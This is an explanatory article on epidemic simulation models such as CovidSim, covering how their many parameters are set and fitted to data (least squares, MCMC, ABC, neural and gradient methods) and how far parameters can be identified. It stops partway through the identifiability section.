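# Can epidemic models with many poorly known parameters give reliable forecasts?

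## What an epidemic simulation is and where its parameters come from

An epidemic model is a set of rules for working out how an infection spreads through a population. Modellers write the rules as equations or as a computer program and supply numbers, called parameters, such as how many days a patient stays infectious. The model then calculates the number of cases, hospital patients and deaths on each day of the epidemic. Health authorities use such models to plan hospital capacity and to compare measures such as closing schools or isolating the sick.

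One of the best-known epidemic simulations is CovidSim, which Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London adapted from its earlier simulation of pandemic influenza. In March 2020 the group used it to compare ways of limiting the spread of covid-19 without drugs or vaccines. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9, estimated that slowing the epidemic without stopping it might at best cut peak demand for hospital care by two thirds and halve the deaths, but would probably still leave hundreds of thousands dead. The report influenced the British government's decision to lock the country down a week later.

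The released code takes 940 input parameters, but there were few British data to check it against. On 14 March 2020, two days before the report came out, ITV News' *Ten more patients with coronavirus die in UK* (2020) put the national death toll at 21 and the number of positive tests at 1,140. That death toll was provisional. In NHS England's *Total number of COVID-19 deaths in England by date of death* (2020), which includes deaths announced up to 1 April, the rows to 14 March add up to 69 hospital deaths in England alone. The same count drops from 271 deaths on 29 March to 96 on 31 March, although the epidemic was still growing, because hospitals had yet to report many of the latest deaths.

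An epidemic model can have hundreds of inputs when only a few short, unreliable data series are available. Whether its output can be trusted depends on what the parameters do, where their values came from and what kind of answer the user wants.

### The simplest model

For most of the twentieth century epidemiologists worked mainly with compartmental models, which divide a population into a few disease states and track how many people are in each. The simplest has three: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and removed (R), the last meaning people who have recovered with immunity or died. Eubank, Eckstrand and colleagues (2020), in *Commentary on Ferguson, et al., "Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions*, give its equations:

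dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here t is time, in days, and S, I and R are fractions of the population that add up to 1. The expression dS/dt is the rate at which S changes. The transmission rate β (beta) is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. It equals the number of contacts a person has each day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. The removal rate γ (gamma) is the fraction of infectious people who recover or die each day, so the average infectious period is 1/γ. If people stay infectious for five days on average, γ is 0.2 per day.

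At the start of an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, S is close to 1, and the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially:

I(t) = I(0)·e^(rt), with r = β − γ

The growth rate r gives a doubling time of about 0.69/r days. The basic reproduction number R0 is the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. A case infects β people a day for 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. It follows that r = γ(R0 − 1), and infections grow only if R0 is above 1. Once some contacts are immune, the reproduction number falls to R = βS/γ. The letter R has two meanings in this field, but from here on it means the reproduction number. Infections peak when R reaches 1.

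If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, then R0 is 2.5, r is 0.3 per day and infections double every 2.3 days. Infections peak once 60% of the population is no longer susceptible, and the epidemic continues until it has infected about 89%. The 89% comes from a formula that Eubank and colleagues also give, R0 = −ln(1 − A)/A, where A is the fraction of the population that eventually catches the disease.

The formula shows that an error in one parameter can have a large effect on one output and a small effect on another. If R0 rises from 2 to 3 and the infectious period stays at five days, the fraction eventually infected rises from 80% to 94%, but the growth rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 per day. After thirty days of unchecked growth, the faster epidemic is about 400 times as large as the slower one.

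R0 depends on how people live as well as on the virus, because β includes how often they come into contact with each other. Social distancing works by lowering β.

### How the parameters multiply

The simplest model needs only two parameters because it leaves so much out. *Epidemiological models and COVID-19* (Iranzo and Pérez-González, 2021) lists its assumptions, including that people become infectious the moment they catch the disease, that β and γ never change, and that every infectious person is equally likely to meet anyone else. Relaxing any of these assumptions adds parameters.

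Covid-19 has a latent period, a few days in which a person carries the infection but can't yet pass it on. Modellers represent it by adding a compartment E, for "exposed", which people leave at a rate σ (sigma), so the average latent period is 1/σ. In the example above, setting this one extra parameter to give a latent period of three days leaves R0 at 2.5 but cuts the growth rate from 0.30 to about 0.15 per day, which lengthens the doubling time from 2.3 days to 4.7.

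To convert infections into occupied hospital beds and deaths, a modeller must also supply the chance that a case needs admission, the chance that an admitted patient needs intensive care, the length of each stay and the chance of dying, usually for each age group separately. In most models these numbers do not affect how the infection spreads, but they can dominate the results that ministers look at. According to Iranzo and Pérez-González, a revision at Imperial that raised the share of hospital patients needing intensive care from 15% to 30% greatly increased the predicted deaths and was a major factor in the decision to lock down.

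Dividing the population into age groups adds even more parameters, because the modeller has to specify how often people in each group meet people in every group, including their own. The number of contact rates is the square of the number of groups, so ten groups need 100 and sixteen need 256. Krauss's *JUNE*, a set of slides on the epidemic model of that name, describes a further refinement that uses a separate table of contacts for each setting, such as home, work and school.

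If a model's compartments are subdivided until each holds one person, the result is an individual-based model, also called an agent-based model. CovidSim is an example. *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020), which reports an independent rerun of CovidSim, describes how it works. The program creates about 70 million simulated people and uses census data to give each area a realistic mix of ages and household sizes. It assigns them to homes, schools and workplaces with plausible commuting distances, and infects a few at random. Whenever an infected person meets an uninfected one, the virus passes with a probability that depends on how close and how long the contact is and on the stage of the illness. Because chance enters at every step, two runs with identical inputs produce different epidemics, so modellers average over many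 runs.

An individual-based model can apply a policy to particular people and places. It can confine the housemates of a simulated case, whereas a compartmental model usually represents household quarantine as an overall cut in β. But the modeller has to set how well the housemates comply. For this one measure, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Planning scenarios for the next 6 months* (2020) specified that housemates stay in for 14 days, that half of households comply, that complying households cut their outside contacts by 75%, and that contacts inside the home double.

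CovidSim's 940 inputs accumulated in this way. They describe the disease, the interventions, the geography and the network of places. The total somewhat overstates the difficulty, because every entry in a table counts as a separate input and many inputs, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the covid-19 runs. It is also unclear how much the extra detail helps. Eubank and colleagues thought CovidSim represented social life simply enough that its general conclusions would resemble those of a simple compartmental model.

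### Where the values come from

Nicolas Hoertel and collaborators built another individual-based model in spring 2020 to study the end of France's first lockdown, and its parameters came from the usual mixture of sources. According to Iranzo and Pérez-González, it simulated 500,000 people and had 194 parameters: 140 on the characteristics of individuals, 33 on social contacts and 21 on the virus. Much of the first group came from national statistics, many of the contact values from earlier research, and most of the virus values from estimates by the Pasteur Institute and Imperial College. Two important numbers, the proportion of cases that went undiagnosed and the risk of infection per contact, were almost entirely unknown. The modellers estimated them by fitting, which means adjusting them until the model reproduced the epidemic so far. For some other inputs, such as how many shopping trips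 people make in a week or how often they meet friends, no data existed, so the modellers assumed values that seemed reasonable.

These sources differ a lot in quality. Census figures are close to exact. Clinical studies of a new disease begin with small groups of patients, often the sickest, and improve within months. Contact surveys, in which volunteers record whom they met during a day, are good evidence of how people mix in ordinary life but poor evidence of how they mix in a pandemic. Where data are missing, experts estimate values by analogy, often with influenza. Fitted values are based on data from the epidemic itself, but they are only as good as the rest of the model, because fitting adjusts them to compensate for errors in the other parameters.

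The R0 values in Imperial's papers changed within three weeks. On 5 March 2020 the group's *Timing and Triggering of NPIs* used values of 2.2 and 2.4. Twenty days later the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team used 2.8 and 3.2, and reported that 2.8 best matched the growth in British deaths and occupied intensive-care beds over the previous nine days. The same document has no such check for its figures on public behaviour. Its central case assumes that 70% of people with symptoms isolate at home and that general social distancing cuts contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. A "good compliance" case raises the 75% to 90%, and a "poor compliance" case lowers it to 66%. These figures are sensible guesses, and the team labelled them as assumptions.

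Modellers could therefore correct R0 using nine days of deaths, but they did not yet have data to correct the parameters that distinguished one policy from another. *Modelling Covid-19 under uncertainty*, a paper from June 2020, makes the same criticism, that modellers could estimate the reproduction number but had no model for the effect of masks, home working or closed schools.

### Forecasts, scenarios and counterfactuals

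How much this matters depends on the question. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Over a week or two, a forecaster can predict deaths fairly well from the current growth rate and the usual delay between infection and death, because most of the people who will die in that time are already infected. These predictions can be good even if the model is wrong about why infections are growing.

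A scenario projection is a claim about what would happen under stated assumptions, for instance if schools closed next Monday. The model must therefore be right about causes, including the effect of the closure on transmission, which cannot be estimated from the epidemic's growth curve before any school has closed. Report 9 made projections of this kind. When the British government published Imperial College's paper among its scientific advice, it added a notice that the results "should not be interpreted as a forecast".

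Projections are also harder to evaluate. In *Modelling intensive care unit capacity under different epidemiological scenarios*, McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021) compared their scenarios for three Western European countries with the intensive-care figures for late 2020. Observed demand fell within the range of the scenarios in all three, but the range was easy to fall within because it extended up to an epidemic with no countermeasures. Where the timing was off, as in France, they attributed the error to the government locking down earlier than the scenario assumed. That is probably right, and it means the comparison is a weak test of the model.

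A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had the past been different. It needs everything a projection needs, and the modeller must also separate the effect of the measures actually in force from everything else that changed at the same time, including precautions people would have taken anyway. No later observation can settle whether the claim is right, because the alternative past never occurred. *Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on the Control of COVID-19 in Iran* estimates that deaths by 21 September 2020 would have been 30.8% lower had Iran brought in its measures a week earlier. It also estimates that 51.8 million people would have caught the disease had Iran done nothing, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 1.9 million to 77.6 million.

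The order of difficulty has exceptions. A three-month forecast can be harder than a scenario because the forecaster has to guess what governments and citizens will do, while the scenario's author specifies it. The order does hold for short horizons, and a good record at one task is weak evidence of ability at the next.

### What "reliable" can mean

People who ask whether a model is reliable may have any of three standards in mind. The most obvious is that its numbers are about right, as when a model forecasts 40,000 deaths and about 40,000 people die. This standard applies to each output separately. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found several sets of assumptions that all produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of people who had been infected or were immune.

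A less demanding standard is that the modeller's intervals contain the true value as often as their stated probability implies, which is about 95 times in 100 for 95% intervals. Statisticians call the share that contain the true value the coverage. An interval can meet this standard and still be too wide to be useful. The Iranian interval of 1.9 to 77.6 million is nearly useless for this reason.

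The last is the right ranking of policies. A government choosing between two measures may only need to know which leads to fewer deaths, not how many people will die under either. Rankings can survive large errors in the parameters. In the simplest model, a lasting 30% cut in β leads to fewer infections than a lasting 10% cut for any R0 above 1, because an error in R0 affects both results in the same direction. Rankings are less reliable when the measures work through different parameters. Whether closing schools works better than isolating the sick depends on how much infection happens in classrooms and how much comes from people without symptoms, and early in 2020 nobody had good values for either. The ranking also depends on what the government wants to minimise. Rice and colleagues reran Report 9's scenarios and found that the best strategies for limiting deaths, demand for intensive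 care and cases were all different.

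## How a simulation is fitted to data

Fitting, which Hoertel's team used for the two unknown numbers in its French model, is also called calibration. *Calibration of individual-based models to epidemiological data* (Hazelbag, Dushoff and colleagues, 2020) lists what a formal calibration needs: target figures from the real epidemic, a strategy for searching parameter values, a measure of how far the output is from the targets, a rule for what counts as close enough, and a rule for when to stop.

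Before searching for parameter values, modellers must choose the data, decide which parameters to leave free, and specify how events in the model produce the observations. These choices often matter more than the search algorithm.

### Decisions before the search

Bazarova, Jadebeck and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models*, fitted a compartmental model to the German covid-19 epidemic of 2020. The model has 15 parameters and eight compartments, which separate people who are infectious without symptoms from those who are ill, severely ill or in intensive care.

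The simulation was fitted to the daily number of covid-19 patients in intensive care. Confirmed cases would have given earlier information, but they also rise when a country tests more people. Testing affects intensive-care figures less, but these figures cover only one of the model's eight compartments, and patients reach it well after they catch the virus.

They then left free five durations (such as the time spent in intensive care), the relative infectiousness of people with symptoms, and a series of factors for how far contacts had fallen in each stretch of the epidemic. They fixed both the baseline contact rate and the chance of infection per contact at 1. The model uses only the product of the two, so no amount of intensive-care data could separate them.

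The last decision is the observation model, which describes how the recorded figures arise from the simulated epidemic. For deaths, it might assume that 1% of infected people die, about three weeks after infection, and that the daily count varies randomly around the expected number. Bazarova and colleagues assumed that reported intensive-care occupancy typically differs from the simulated figure by about its square root, or 20 patients when the model gives 400. Their distribution also allows for occasional outliers. The observation model should also include reporting habits. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) includes a test epidemic in which 5% of weekend infections are not counted until Monday. If the observation model leaves out a pattern like this, the fit attributes it to transmission.

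### Least squares and likelihood

The oldest measure of misfit is the sum of squared differences between data and model:

SS(θ) = Σ (y_t − x_t(θ))²

Here θ (theta) is the set of free parameters, y_t is the observed figure on day t, and x_t(θ) is the model's figure for that day. A search algorithm looks for the θ that makes the sum smallest. It may try every point on a grid, or start at one point and move repeatedly towards a better fit.

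Least squares needs only a data series and a model that produces a matching curve, and it returns a single best set of parameter values. However, the search can settle on values that fit better than any nearby values but are not the best overall. Large numbers also dominate the sum of squared errors. A 10% error at a peak of 5,000 patients adds 250,000 to the sum, while a 10% error when there are 100 patients adds only 100, so the fit may match the peak closely and the early growth poorly.

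The likelihood avoids the second problem because it takes account of how much scatter to expect. It is the probability of the observed data if the parameter values were true. Suppose that a slow epidemic would lead to an average of 20 deaths tomorrow and a fast one to 30, and that 24 people die. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events, the chance of exactly 24 deaths is 5.6% in the slow epidemic and 4.3% in the fast one. The data favour the slow epidemic by 1.3 to 1. For a series of days the modeller multiplies the daily probabilities together:

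L(θ) = p(y_1 | θ) × p(y_2 | θ) × … × p(y_T | θ)

The θ with the highest likelihood is the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the scatter is normally distributed with the same variance every day, least squares gives the same estimate. To get a confidence interval for one parameter, the modeller can fix it at several values, refit all the others each time, and see how quickly the likelihood falls as the fixed value moves away from the estimate.

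A likelihood can be misleading if its observation model is wrong. Multiplying daily probabilities assumes that the errors on different days are independent, but a hospital that reports late on Tuesday will often still be late on Wednesday. Treating their errors as independent counts the same evidence several times and makes the intervals too narrow. Hazelbag and colleagues point out that time series usually violate this assumption, which many fitting methods make.

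### Bayes' rule and Markov chain Monte Carlo

Maximum likelihood ignores anything known about the parameters beforehand. Bayes' rule includes it:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability given to the parameter values before seeing the data. The posterior, p(θ | y), is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, p(y | θ), and divided by a constant, p(y), that makes the total probability equal 1. In the example above, suppose earlier outbreaks had suggested a 25% chance that the epidemic was slow. After the day with 24 deaths, that chance would rise only to 30%. Ten independent days with equally strong evidence would raise it to 83%.

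If the data contain no information about a parameter, its posterior is the same as its prior. The choice of prior therefore matters most for the parameters that are hardest to measure. Bazarova and colleagues took their priors for the illness from earlier research, such as a median of 10 days in intensive care with a 95% range of about 7 to 15. They at first allowed the fall in contacts to take any value from none to total.

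With twenty free parameters, p(y) is impractical to calculate directly, because that means adding up prior times likelihood over every combination of values. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) estimates the posterior without it. The algorithm starts from one set of values, proposes a slightly different set, and calculates prior times likelihood for both. If the new set scores higher, the algorithm moves there. If it scores lower, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old, and otherwise stays where it is. It doesn't need p(y), which would cancel out of this ratio. After many steps, the share of steps spent in any region of parameter values approximates that region's posterior probability.

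Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) needs a prior, a computable likelihood and a model fast enough to run many thousands of times. It draws a large sample of parameter sets from the posterior, and the sample preserves the correlations between parameters. Running the model with each set gives a range of forecasts. The sample can misrepresent the posterior if the chain moves through the possible values too slowly. Modellers check for this by starting several chains from different values and calculating a statistic called R-hat, which is close to 1 when the chains have similar distributions.

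In the German fit, the chains agreed after about 18 minutes of computing for three separate 31-day periods. For a single 201-day period with 21 free parameters, the run took over five hours and no parameter converged, with R-hat reaching 1.605. The chains still agreed fairly well on the number of intensive-care patients, because quite different parameter values can produce nearly the same curve.

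### Fitting without a likelihood

For an individual-based model such as CovidSim, even the likelihood can't be computed directly, because the probability of the observed deaths is a sum over every possible history of who infected whom, and there are far too many histories to add up. Running the simulation is easy by comparison, and several fitting methods only require running it.

The most direct is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). In its basic form:

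1. Draw a set of parameter values at random from the prior.
2. Run the simulation with those values.
3. Reduce the output to the same summary figures as the data, such as weekly deaths, and measure the distance between the two.
4. Keep the set if the distance is below a chosen tolerance, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat until enough sets have been kept.

The parameter sets that are kept approximate the posterior. The approximation improves as the tolerance shrinks, but fewer runs succeed. Its accuracy also depends on which summary figures are used, since weekly deaths contain much more information about the timing of transmission than total deaths do. The main limit is the number of parameters. If a good fit requires each parameter to lie in the right tenth of its prior range, one run in 10 succeeds with one parameter, one in 100,000 with five, and one in ten billion with ten. Refined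 versions propose new values close to those that have already worked, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Particle filtering suits models that include chance events and data that arrive day by day. The modeller starts, for example, 1,000 simulated epidemics, called particles, and runs each forward to the next observation. The algorithm weights each particle by the probability of that observation given the particle's state. It then draws a new set of 1,000 in proportion to the weights, so epidemics that match the data are copied and the others are dropped. The filter estimates the current state of the epidemic, such as the number of people infected today, and the likelihood, which the modeller can use inside MCMC. It fails when few particles are close to what happened, because nearly all the weight then falls on a handful of them and the new set is mostly copies of those few.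 It also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate set of parameters needs its own 1,000 simulations.

History matching asks which parameter values can be ruled out. The modeller runs the simulation at a few hundred well-spread points and fits an emulator to the results. An emulator is a fast statistical approximation that predicts the simulation's output at untried values and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. For each candidate set of values, the modeller calculates an implausibility:

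I(θ) = |observed − emulated(θ)| / √(V_emulator + V_data + V_model)

The three variances stand for the emulator's uncertainty, the error in the data and the expected difference between the model and reality. If hospitals recorded 1,000 admissions and the emulator predicts 1,600, with standard deviations of 100 for the emulator, 50 for the data and 150 for the model, the implausibility is 600/187, or 3.2. Modellers usually discard parameter values that score above 3, so they would discard these. In the next wave they run the simulation only on the remaining values, where a new emulator is more accurate and can rule out more.

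History matching leaves a region of parameter values not yet excluded, with no probabilities attached to them. The region can be empty, which means that the model cannot reproduce the data to within the stated errors. History matching is therefore one of the few fitting methods that can reject the model, but it depends on a realistic value for V_model. If V_model is too small, the method excludes good parameter values, and if it is too large, the method excludes almost nothing.

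### What modellers have done in practice

Hazelbag and colleagues looked at how researchers calibrated individual-based models of HIV, malaria and tuberculosis between 2013 and 2018. They found 84 studies, of which 56 estimated the effect of an intervention.

Only 40 of the 84 studies combined a numerical measure of fit with a search algorithm. Of these, 14 searched for the best fit, half of them on a simple grid. The other 26, fewer than a third of all the studies, used a method that measures the uncertainty of the parameters by producing a distribution of their values. The most common of these methods was approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), with eight studies, and three HIV studies used history matching with an emulator. In the remaining 44 studies, the reviewers either could not tell how the authors had searched (32) or found an informal method that nobody else could repeat, such as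 adjusting the values by hand (12). Only 31 of the 84 studies reported any validation of the model, and 14 explained why they had chosen their method.

The typical study adjusted 10 parameters to match 23 target figures. Of the 55 studies for which the reviewers could count both, 17 had more free parameters than targets. These counts are rough because the reviewers often had to work them out from graphs. The 23 targets probably provide less information than 23 independent figures would, because many come from a single time series, in which each value largely repeats the one before.

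Some researchers tried an algorithm and gave up on it. One group went back to judging by eye because its numerical methods had not fitted the curves closely enough. Hazelbag and colleagues suggest that such searches can fail because many combinations of parameter values fit about equally well. Tuning by hand then produces one of those combinations without showing that others exist, which is worse than a failed search because readers get no warning.

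The review does not cover covid-19 and leaves open how far its findings apply to other diseases. But the epidemics it does cover were long established, and modellers had years to work on them. Reporting has been slow to improve. *Calibration of transmission-dynamic infectious disease models* (Dankwa, Cavalli and colleagues, 2025) noted that the field still had no standard framework for reporting a calibration, and proposed one that covers the calibration's purpose, inputs, process and outputs.

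### Neural networks in place of repeated simulation

Researchers who skip formal calibration often do so because it takes too much computing time. Since 2020, researchers have tried to reduce that time with neural networks, which they use in two ways.

One option is to replace the simulation with a surrogate, a neural network that is trained on the detailed model's output and does the same job as an emulator. *MEmilio* (2026) describes a German software package for epidemic modelling that includes surrogates that account for travel between regions and the strictness of countermeasures. In *ABM-UDE*, Murgai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) trained their surrogate on individual-based simulations that needed some of the world's largest supercomputers and were too slow for hospitals planning from one night to the next. They kept the usual equations for susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered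 people and used a neural network only for the contact rate, so the surrogate cannot create or lose people.

The other way is to train a network to go from data to parameters. In neural posterior estimation, the main form of simulation-based inference, the modeller draws many parameter sets from the prior and simulates an epidemic with each. From these simulations, the network learns to produce, for any epidemic curve, a probability distribution over the parameters behind it. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (2026) describes the approach as a generalisation of ABC. ABC discards every run that doesn't fit the data closely enough, whereas neural posterior estimation uses every run to train the network. Once trained, the network can process a new data series almost at once, provided the model and the prior stay the same.

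Bazarova and colleagues compared this method with MCMC on the German data. They used 50,000 simulations for each 31-day period and 100,000 for the 201-day period, and repeated the training 16 times. The errors below are the typical difference (root mean square) between the average fitted curve and the reported number of intensive-care patients.

| Period in 2020 | Time, MCMC | Time, network | Error, MCMC | Error, network |
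|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days from 24 April | about 1,077 s | 71 s | 32 | 66 |
| 31 days from 1 October | about 1,077 s | 61 s | 14 | 86 |
| 31 days from 10 November | about 1,077 s | 60 s | 18 | 99 |
| 201 days from 24 April | 19,102 s | 157 s | 23 | 326 |

The network was 15 to 18 times as fast as MCMC for the short periods and about 120 times as fast for the long one, although it ran on a graphics processor and MCMC on an ordinary one. Its errors were two to six times as large for the short periods and 14 times as large for the long one, so the paper is generous in calling the predictive performance comparable. The network's posteriors were also generally wider. One reason the paper suggests is that the network was trained on simulated curves without observation noise, so the two methods were not solving quite the same problem. The MCMC run for the 201 days had not converged, so there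 is no firm reference for that period.

The choice of prior also mattered a great deal for the long period. With 15 separate contact factors and wide limits on each, the prior produced very different epidemics, many of them absurd. Most of the training effort would have gone into curves unlike anything that had happened, so the researchers narrowed the limits for both methods. They did this after comparing the simulated curves with the observed one, which let the data influence the prior as well as the likelihood. This is common and often sensible, but the posterior then overstates how much was learned from the fit.

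Neural estimators also have a weakness that MCMC lacks. No model is exactly right, but given enough data, MCMC still settles on the parameter values that bring the model closest to reality. A neural network may instead be given real data unlike anything in its training, and *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) warns that the network's posterior can then be inaccurate. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) argues that a posterior that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide, because it rules out values that may be true. By that standard, the wide posteriors in the German study were the safer kind of mistake.

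In *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models*, Najafzadehkhoei, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that returns a single estimate of each parameter. They tested it against approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) on 5,000 simulated epidemics of 60 days. The network took 2.35 seconds per fit and ABC took 77.4. The average error in R0 was 0.06 for the network and 1.89 for ABC.

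That comparison favors the network, which was given the true recovery rate while ABC had to estimate it, although according to the paper this helped only slightly. The test epidemics also came from the same parameter ranges as the training epidemics. R0 lay between 1 and 5, so always guessing 3 would give an average error of 1.0. ABC's error was about twice that, which makes this ABC run a poor benchmark. The network also did badly on the chance of infection per contact, with an average error of 0.072, while the ranges in the paper imply an average true value of only about 0.053.

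### Searching by gradient

Engineers can train a neural network with millions of parameters because they can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every parameter at once to reduce the error. Individual-based models normally have no usable gradient, because whether a simulated person catches the virus depends on a random number. If the random numbers stay the same and the chance of infection rises from 0.300 to 0.301, the result changes only for people whose numbers fall between those two values. As the chance of infection rises, the model's output therefore stays flat and then jumps.

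Differentiable models replace the jumps with smooth approximations, at least when calculating the gradient. *Differentiable Agent-based Epidemiology* (2022) introduced the best-known epidemic example, GradABM, which simulates millions of people in a few seconds.

Gradients do not always improve the fit. In *Differentiable Agent-Based Simulation for Gradient-Guided Simulation-Based Optimization*, Andelfinger (2021) fitted an epidemic on a network within a 12-hour limit. Two evolutionary searches, which use no gradients, put 0.7% and 1.1% of the simulated people in the wrong disease state, while the gradient methods got about 2% wrong. Gradients are more useful when there are more parameters to fit. In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) fitted nine parameters, including the start and end dates of a quarantine, in a simulated population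 of 2,000. Their gradient method gave high probability to the true values, while a rival method that did not use the model's gradient missed a few. The data came from the model itself, so the test does not show how well either method would fit a real epidemic.

They also tested four ways of approximating the gradient. All four worked when everyone could infect everyone else, where an individual-based model behaves much like the simple compartmental one. When each person had contact with only 0.5% of the population, or about ten people, three of the methods failed, one by several orders of magnitude. The fourth stayed accurate, but its results were noisy and it needed ten times as much computing as the two least demanding methods. This is a serious restriction, because a main reason for building individual-based models is that real people have limited circles of contacts.

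Gao, Li and An (2026) tested a differentiable model, *DEpiABS*, on real data. Their program ran 200 to 250 times as fast as an unoptimised version. They compared the model's forecasts of covid-19 deaths in ten Massachusetts counties with GradABM's, dividing the total absolute error by the total number of deaths. On this measure, a forecast of no deaths would score exactly 1. DEpiABS scored 0.92 and the best version of GradABM 0.97, so neither did much better than that. Both did well on influenza-like illness, where DEpiABS scored 0.32 and GradABM 0.41, although GradABM did better on two other measures of error.

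DEpiABS reached these scores with 500 simulated people, after rescaling its output to have the same average and spread as the real series used for fitting. The model therefore determines only the shape of the curve, so the fit cannot use the number of deaths to estimate how deadly the disease is.

A simpler model may be enough when the target is a single curve. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes a compartmental model that groups people by their number of contacts. Fitting it to a simulated epidemic took 0.34 seconds on a laptop and recovered the transmission rate to within 13% and the fatality rate to within 6%. GradABM needs about 400 seconds on a graphics processor for each county. The compartmental model is faster partly because its task was easier: it had only two free parameters and was not tested on GradABM's data.

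### Does faster fitting add information?

Faster fitting by itself adds no information about the parameters, because under Bayes' rule the posterior depends only on the data, the model and the prior. Two algorithms that both work correctly will give the same posterior, however long they take. A neural network trained only on simulated epidemics cannot contain facts about a real epidemic that the simulation lacks, and it adds approximation errors.

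The 2026 studies support this. Najafzadehkhoei and colleagues could not recover the contact, recovery and transmission rates together, even with a more sophisticated network or more data. They concluded that an epidemic curve from this kind of model may in effect depend on only two numbers. In the German study, both methods gave longer illnesses for people with symptoms in the autumn than in the spring. The researchers warn against taking this as a change in the disease, since a longer illness may simply have been necessary for the model to match the intensive-care curve.

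Faster fitting does let modellers refit every day as new figures arrive, fit several versions of a model instead of one, and replace hand tuning with methods that return a distribution of parameter values, which shows uncertainty that a single set of values would hide. Setting up a fit is also becoming less work. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026), an AI agent carried out modelling tasks, including calibrations, in 50 sessions, and a purpose-built interface roughly halved the time and cost of fitting a model and projecting it forward. The study measured the resources the agent used but not the accuracy of its estimates.

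To learn more about the parameters, modellers need a different kind of data, such as blood tests that show how many people have been infected, or direct measurements that narrow the priors. For this reason, Bazarova and colleagues suggest adding other data sources to the intensive-care figures.

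## When different parameter values fit equally well

Even when the model is right and the search finds the best-fitting parameter values, those values may be wrong, because several sets of values may produce the same curve. A parameter is identifiable if the available data determine its value. Many parameters of epidemic models are not identifiable. This problem arises even in the simplest model in the first weeks of an outbreak, when governments have to choose their measures.

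### One early curve, three epidemics

Suppose that new infections in a city grow at r = 0.2 per day, which doubles them every three and a half days. In the model with susceptible, infectious and removed people, which epidemiologists call the SIR model, the early growth rate is β − γ. Any transmission rate β and removal rate γ that differ by 0.2 therefore fit the curve, including these three pairs:

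| β | γ | Infectious period | R0 | Share eventually infected | Growth rate after a 40% cut in β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 days | 3 | 94% | +0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 days | 2 | 80% | +0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.5 days | 1.5 | 58% | −0.04 |

The same growth can come from people who infect others slowly for ten days or quickly for two and a half. Measures such as closing bars lower β but not γ, so their effect depends on how large β was, which can't be determined from the growth rate alone. After a 40% cut in β, daily infections still double every 9 days if R0 is 3, rising elevenfold in a month. If R0 is 2, they double every 17 days and rise threefold in a month. If R0 is 1.5, they halve every 17 days and fall by 70% in a month. To stop growth, the city needs to cut β by 67%, 50% or 33%, respectively.

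The height of the curve doesn't show which pair is right, because nobody counted how many people were infectious at the start. New infections on day t number β·I(0)·e^(0.2t), where I(0) is the number of people who were infectious on day 0. If the city had 12 new infections that day, the three pairs require I(0) to be 40, 30 and 20.

Most infections also go unrecorded. If the authorities record a fraction p of them, the daily count is

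reported cases on day t = p·β·I(0)·e^(rt)

The early data determine the product of p, β and I(0), but not their individual values. With β = 0.3, 40 infectious people and complete reporting produce the same counts as 400 infectious people and one case in ten reported. Either way, the authorities have recorded about 3,600 cases by day 20. In a city of a million, either 0.4% or 3.6% of residents have then caught the disease, and if 36 of those infected die, the risk of death is either 1% or 0.1%.

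In *Stochasticity and Practical Identifiability in Epidemic Models*, Mattamira and Feldman (2025) similarly found 100 pairs of transmission and recovery rates that fitted the same cumulative case counts about equally well in a population of 1,000. They then modeled a 60% cut in transmission one week after the first case. Depending on the pair, the reduction in the final number of cases ranged from slight to 75%.

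### Structural and practical identifiability

The three pairs give the same curve only while nearly everyone is still susceptible. An epidemic that infects 94% of a city eventually looks different from one that infects 58%, so complete and perfect data would be enough to tell the pairs apart. Modellers therefore distinguish between what perfect data could determine and what the real data do determine.

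Let y(t, θ) be the noise-free output of a model with parameters θ. The parameter θ_i is structurally identifiable if

y(t, θ) = y(t, θ′) at all times t implies θ_i = θ′_i

In words, two parameter sets that give identical output must agree on this parameter. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, call a parameter globally identifiable if this condition holds for every alternative parameter set θ′, and locally identifiable if it holds only for those close to θ. In the local case, a few separate values may still fit the data exactly.

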